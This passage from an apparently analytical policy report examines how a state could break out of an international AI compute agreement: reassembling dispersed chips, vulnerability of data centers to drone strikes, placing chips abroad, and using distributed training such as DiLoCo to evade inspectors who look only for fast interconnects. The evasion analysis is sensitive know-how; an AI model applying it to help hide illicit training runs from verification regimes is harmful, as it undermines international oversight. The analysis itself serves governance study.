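Dispersal makes a fleet harder to disable before the state gathers it, because an attacker would have to find and reach 125 sites. But the state then has to bring the chips to a prepared site, where they are a single target again. Other states could focus on that site and ignore most of the places the chips came from.

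Data centers are vulnerable to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, a day after American and Israeli attacks on Iran began. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage.

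According to Brookings, an attacker can take a large cluster offline without destroying the chips, by damaging the cooling, transformers or generators. Reinforced buildings, underground halls and air defenses can help, but they are expensive and may not reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. The reference fleet would be especially exposed during reassembly, when the new servers would depend on equipment that the state could not quickly replace.

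The strikes are weaker evidence about a breakout by a major power, because Iran attacked commercial facilities in smaller countries during a war that had already started. Bombing a data center in the United States or China would risk war with a nuclear power, and a government might decide against it even if it were technically easy. Damaging a few transformers would also cause international alarm out of proportion to the delay it added to a 146-day run.

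A state could also prepare more sites than it needed. The small run needs only about 15 megawatts, which many ordinary data centers can supply, so the state could choose the destination at the last moment. Several spare sites for the full 142 megawatts would be harder to keep, because each would be expensive and conspicuous. A threat to disable the destination is therefore more credible for the larger runs, which also give an attacker more time.

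### Placing chips in other countries

National borders can delay reassembly much more than distance can. A truck may need only three days to cross a continent, but a host government that supports the agreement can refuse to release the chips. Scher and colleagues mention an option their draft leaves out, in which countries would place key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

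If half of the reference fleet were abroad and the hosts kept it, the state would have 50,000 H100s left. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then take 310 days, including reassembly, instead of 176. The extra 134 days are more than four times the delay that dispersal within the country adds. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the total would rise from 59 days to 76. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take no longer, because the state would need only 10,800 of its remaining chips. To slow that run, an agreement would have to place at least about nine-tenths of the chips abroad.

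The protection depends on the host country. An ally might return the chips, and a weak host might not be able to stop their owner from seizing them. Brookings warns that host governments could use foreign data centers as leverage in diplomatic disputes and could have legal powers over the companies running them. It also notes that H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, unlike some larger chips such as the Cerebras WSE-3. A host might use the chips for its own prohibited run, so it would also have to be supervised under the agreement.

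Scher and colleagues also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Another of their ideas is to make new chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Either measure would leave the chips near their users while giving other countries some control over them, but it would fail if the owner found a way around it.

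### Training across distant sites

All of these delays would disappear if distributed training let the state leave its chips where they are and connect the sites by network.

In ordinary training, chips exchange data at every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method from Google, reduces this traffic by giving each site its own copy of the model. A site trains its copy for many steps on its own share of the data, and then sends only the resulting change in the model's weights. If there are M sites, the system combines the changes:

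shared change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site M) ÷ M

The method uses the average of the sites' changes to update the shared model, then sends the updated model to every site. If the sites exchange changes every 100 steps instead of at each step, traffic falls by a factor of 100. A later version of the method sends the model in pieces, so the connection carries a steady flow instead of a burst and the chips can keep working while the data travels.

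Both versions require the sites to keep pace with each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes this requirement. A central program updates the shared model once enough sites have reported, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails or falls behind can rejoin later without stopping the others.

The Google team reports that models trained this way perform about as well as those trained conventionally. The team also simulated hardware failures with 150,000 chips, somewhat more than the reference fleet. A single system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 99 percent for one split into 16 groups. But the team's physical experiments used only thousands of chips, and it simulated at most 16 groups, far fewer than 125 dispersed sites.

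Training across distant sites has been tested on real networks as well as in simulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, matched the quality of training in one data center. A full copy of that model in 16-bit numbers is 24 gigabytes, so sending it over a 5-gigabit link takes about 40 seconds. Sending a trillion-parameter model would take nearly an hour, which may be acceptable if the sites exchange updates only every few hours.

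These speeds are well below the 25 gigabits a second in Scher and colleagues' definition of a cluster. The state would still be breaking their rules by networking the chips for one task, but inspectors looking only for fast connections could miss the violation.

Moving the chips would save no time if distributed training were efficient enough. If the sites together worked at a fraction e of the speed of a single cluster, training without moving any chips would take W ÷ (100,000 × e) days. The break-even efficiency is the value of e at which this equals the total time when the best number of chips is moved.

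| Training run | Total time if the state moves chips | Break-even efficiency of distributed training |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 days | 3 percent |
| 10^25 FLOP | 22 days | 13 percent |
| 10^26 FLOP | 59 days | 49 percent |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 176 days | 83 percent |

For the smallest run, even very inefficient distributed training would be faster than trucking the chips to one site first. For the largest, distributed training would be faster only if it were almost as efficient as a single cluster, and the state might prefer to spend a month moving the chips.

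Very small sites are harder to use this way because each must hold a complete copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes in total, could train a model of up to about 80 billion parameters. A site with 800 H100s has 50 times as much memory and could hold a model of several trillion parameters. Scher and colleagues included memory in their cluster limit to hinder illicit distributed training.

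Companies have been slower to adopt the method than these results might suggest. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training over the public internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible for the largest models, but doubts that the organizers of these projects will gather enough computing power to match the leading companies this decade. A state with a dispersed fleet would not have that problem, since it would already have the chips.

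Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who is training the most advanced models. It adds that a shift to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, could make this harder. Many of those attempts can run at separate sites with little communication. Scher and Thiergart argue that companies use large data centers because nothing forbids them, but if an agreement prohibited large training runs, violators would have a reason to spread those runs across many sites.

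The draft would restrict research into distributed training, but Google has already published its method. While inspectors were present, limits on each site's external bandwidth would be more effective, but in an open breakout the state could remove the equipment that enforced them. If fast fiber cables still ran to the building, reconnecting a site might take hours or days, far less than moving its servers. Dispersal can only be relied on to add weeks if the sites have no such cables or if other states can quickly cut the sites off.
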